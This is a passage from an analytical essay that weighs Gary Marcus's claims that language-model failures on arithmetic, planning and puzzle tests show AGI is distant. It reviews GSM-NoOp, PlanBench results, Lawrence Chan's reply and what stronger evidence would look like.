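A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The original study found a decline in model after model, but that doesn't necessarily make up for weak results on each one, because all the models answered the same problems with the same larger numbers and could all have done worse for the same reason. Trouble with larger numbers supports Marcus's complaint about arithmetic more than the claim about reasoning. A calculator may not completely fix this trouble, though. Długosz and colleagues cite a study by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers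 often made a model's reasoning worse even when other software did the calculations.

Another part of the Apple study, called GSM-NoOp, added irrelevant details to the problems. For example, a problem might say that Ana picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and that five of Tuesday's apples are small, then ask how many she has. The answer is 70, but a model that uses every number in the problem might subtract the five. Marcus called the result "particularly damning" and noted that researchers at Stanford had found a similar weakness in 2017.

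He is right that this is more worrying than the changed names, because real problems are full of irrelevant details. But Długosz and colleagues left this test out, and they retested only models from the original study. There doesn't seem to be a published score on the test for any leading model of 2026, so we can't tell whether the weakness has lasted.

### Planning puzzles with new names

Marcus also cites tests of o1 by Subbarao Kambhampati's group, in which the model did acceptably on small planning problems but much worse on larger ones. The group's PlanBench tests include Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle that replaces the usual names for the actions and conditions with unrelated words. The two versions are the same problem to a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on familiar phrases about blocks should do much worse on the mystery version.

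*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 92% of 300 ordinary puzzles but only 18% of the renamed ones. Reasoning models generally did better on both, though one of the best, QwQ-32B, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed puzzle.

The updated version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of PlanBench puzzles. Each model first tried the puzzles alone, then translated them into a formal language for a conventional planning program to solve.

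| Puzzles | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics, renamed | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini's scores show that a language model can plan without outside help, though someone who tested only GPT-5.4 could have concluded the opposite. The scores are somewhat uncertain because each comes from three runs of 50 problems and another language model judged the answers. The gap between the two models is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but it may partly reflect how much reasoning each one did.

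*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) used a better method, testing models on new tasks that they could not have seen in training and checking every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, while GPT-5 did about as well as leading conventional planners. Removing all meaningful names from the tasks lowered performance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still competed with the best planners.

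The fall is some support for Marcus, because a system that applied a rule to symbols would do equally well whatever the symbols were called. But the fall is now only partial. In 2024 a forecaster could reasonably have taken the planning failures as evidence of a lasting limit. By 2026 the best language models had largely overcome them, at least on puzzles of the sizes tested.

### What newer models still get wrong

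Recent models still fail at tasks that look simple. *A2RBench* (2026) gave several of OpenAI's models 108 abstract puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 23% of them, while the older GPT-5 solved 38%. Davis and Marcus warned in 2022 that a newer model won't necessarily solve everything an older one could, and this looks like an example. But GPT-5.4 used only about 1,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 3,200 for GPT-5, which may explain its lower score.

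Models can also give a correct answer for a bad reason. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5 on syllogisms, short arguments such as "all dogs are mammals, all mammals are animals, so all dogs are animals". When long strings of random symbols replaced the words, the model judged every argument correctly, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. With single words, both the judgement and the explanation were right in 93.4% of its answers.

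A wrong explanation is a fault in a system that people want to check. But it doesn't support the paper's title, because one 2025 model's mistakes can't establish what machine learning will never do. A forecaster would also need to know how often educated adults explain such arguments correctly before treating 93.4% as a sign that AGI is far away.

### Chan's reply and Marcus's seven replies

In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, the researcher Lawrence Chan responds at length to the Apple paper and Marcus's essay. He reran the Tower of Hanoi test and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided working through the moves when there were nine or more disks, much as Goedecke had found with DeepSeek-R1. Claude described the correct algorithm, then gave a wrong list of moves.

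Chan argues that even if language models never carry out thousands of steps by hand without a mistake, this wouldn't show that they can't reason in a general way. He says he couldn't reliably write out 1,023 moves himself and would write a program instead. He is interested in the kind of intelligence needed to notice when a program would be better, which researchers and salespeople also use in their work.

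He places the paper in a sixty-year tradition of claims about what neural networks fundamentally can't do. He says critics typically choose a simple task, show that current networks fail at it, and infer a permanent limit. He thinks a convincing critique would need a strong trend or a relevant mathematical result, rather than a few toy examples. It would also need to address the reasons people are optimistic, such as the models' skill at programming, and explain why researchers won't overcome the problem. He points out that GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers in 2020.

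Past progress doesn't prove that progress will continue, and the next critic could be right even though earlier ones were wrong. But Chan's demand for an explanation of why the failure will last is fair. Without one, a model's failure on a puzzle today doesn't show that AGI is far off, because later models might solve it.

Marcus's follow-up essay answers seven objections to the Apple paper. The table sets out his answers and how each bears on AGI.

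| Objection | Marcus's answer | What follows for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| People fail at such puzzles too | We should expect more of machines | Matters only if AGI must compute better than people |
| The answers are too long for the models | Not with eight disks | The failure is real, but may not last |
| An intern wrote the paper | Irrelevant, and she had experienced co-authors | Nothing |
| Bigger models might do better | True, but nobody knows in advance how big is big enough | Concedes that the failure may not last |
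| Models can solve the puzzles with code | Sometimes, and this vindicates neurosymbolic AI | Concedes that tools can help |
| There are only four puzzles | Dozens of other papers agree | Depends on whether their findings are independent and lasting |
| Everyone knew this already | Then why expect these models to lead to AGI? | Asks optimists for their reasons |

He defends the paper successfully in several of these exchanges. The essay is weaker as an argument that AGI is remote, because his answers about bigger models and code concede much of what that argument needs. He still has his complaint about predictability. He adds a Salesforce study in which models succeeded only 35% of the time at tasks that took several turns of conversation, and concludes that "the current tech is not to be trusted". That conclusion is well supported for mid-2025, but it concerns how far people should have trusted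 the models then, not when AGI will come.

His question to the optimists is a good one. They can answer it by pointing to how quickly models have improved at programming, mathematics and longer tasks. That evidence has to be judged on its own merits, because the weakness of an argument that AGI is far away doesn't show that it is near.

### Why "easy for people" is a poor guide

Apple's Tower of Hanoi test required a complete list of moves in a fixed format, which many adults would find hard. Marcus says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, which makes the models' failure seem disqualifying, but a child playing with real disks can see where they all are and has to think only about the next move.

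Even when the task is the same, how hard it is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, but language models can be very good at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. On a set of everyday planning problems in La Malfa and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 scored 85% at arranging meetings with friends around a city but 5% at planning trips between cities, a gap nobody would expect in a person. The planning program, which had made up for GPT-5.4's weakness on the block puzzles, didn't help it with the trips, while Gemini scored 98% on the trips without the program.

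The same jaggedness makes success on one task weaker evidence of success on others. Someone who saw only GPT-5.4's meetings score would have been far too confident in it as a travel agent. People who dismiss failure on the Tower of Hanoi as one odd gap in a model's abilities shouldn't treat success on a single benchmark as proof of general ability.

One success without outside help shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, while one failure shows that it isn't perfectly reliable.

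### What stronger evidence would look like

A puzzle failure would be much better evidence that AGI is far off if the test met several conditions:

- **The problems are new.** The testers draw them at random from a stated range and publish every result, so that they can't search for failures and developers can't train on the answers.
- **The tool policy is clear.** The testers run each model with and without tools, and state how much reasoning it may do. A failure with tools matters more for most definitions of AGI.
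- **The failure persists.** Several companies' models keep failing over successive generations, even though the developers know about the problem and are trying to fix it.
- **The ability matters.** People succeed under the same conditions, and the work expected of an AGI depends on the ability.

ARC-AGI-3 shows why a failure needs to persist before it counts as evidence that AGI is remote. The best model scored 0.5% on its private games when they were new in March 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in September, which was a reason to reconsider any conclusion from the March score that AGI was remote.

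Suppose models had an 80% chance of failing a test that met all these conditions if AGI was far off, but only a 20% chance if it was near. A failure would then raise the forecaster's probability that AGI is far off from 60% to 86%, and a success would lower it to 27%.

Of the tests Marcus has cited, the one with irrelevant details could come closest to being evidence against AGI soon. Almost any job requires ignoring what doesn't matter, and a calculator doesn't help with that. Chan, who rejects the argument from the Tower of Hanoi, says that if models continued to be easily distracted by such details, that could be a good reason to expect the current approach to reach a dead end. To find out whether they still are, researchers would first have to write new problems of this kind and try them on current models.
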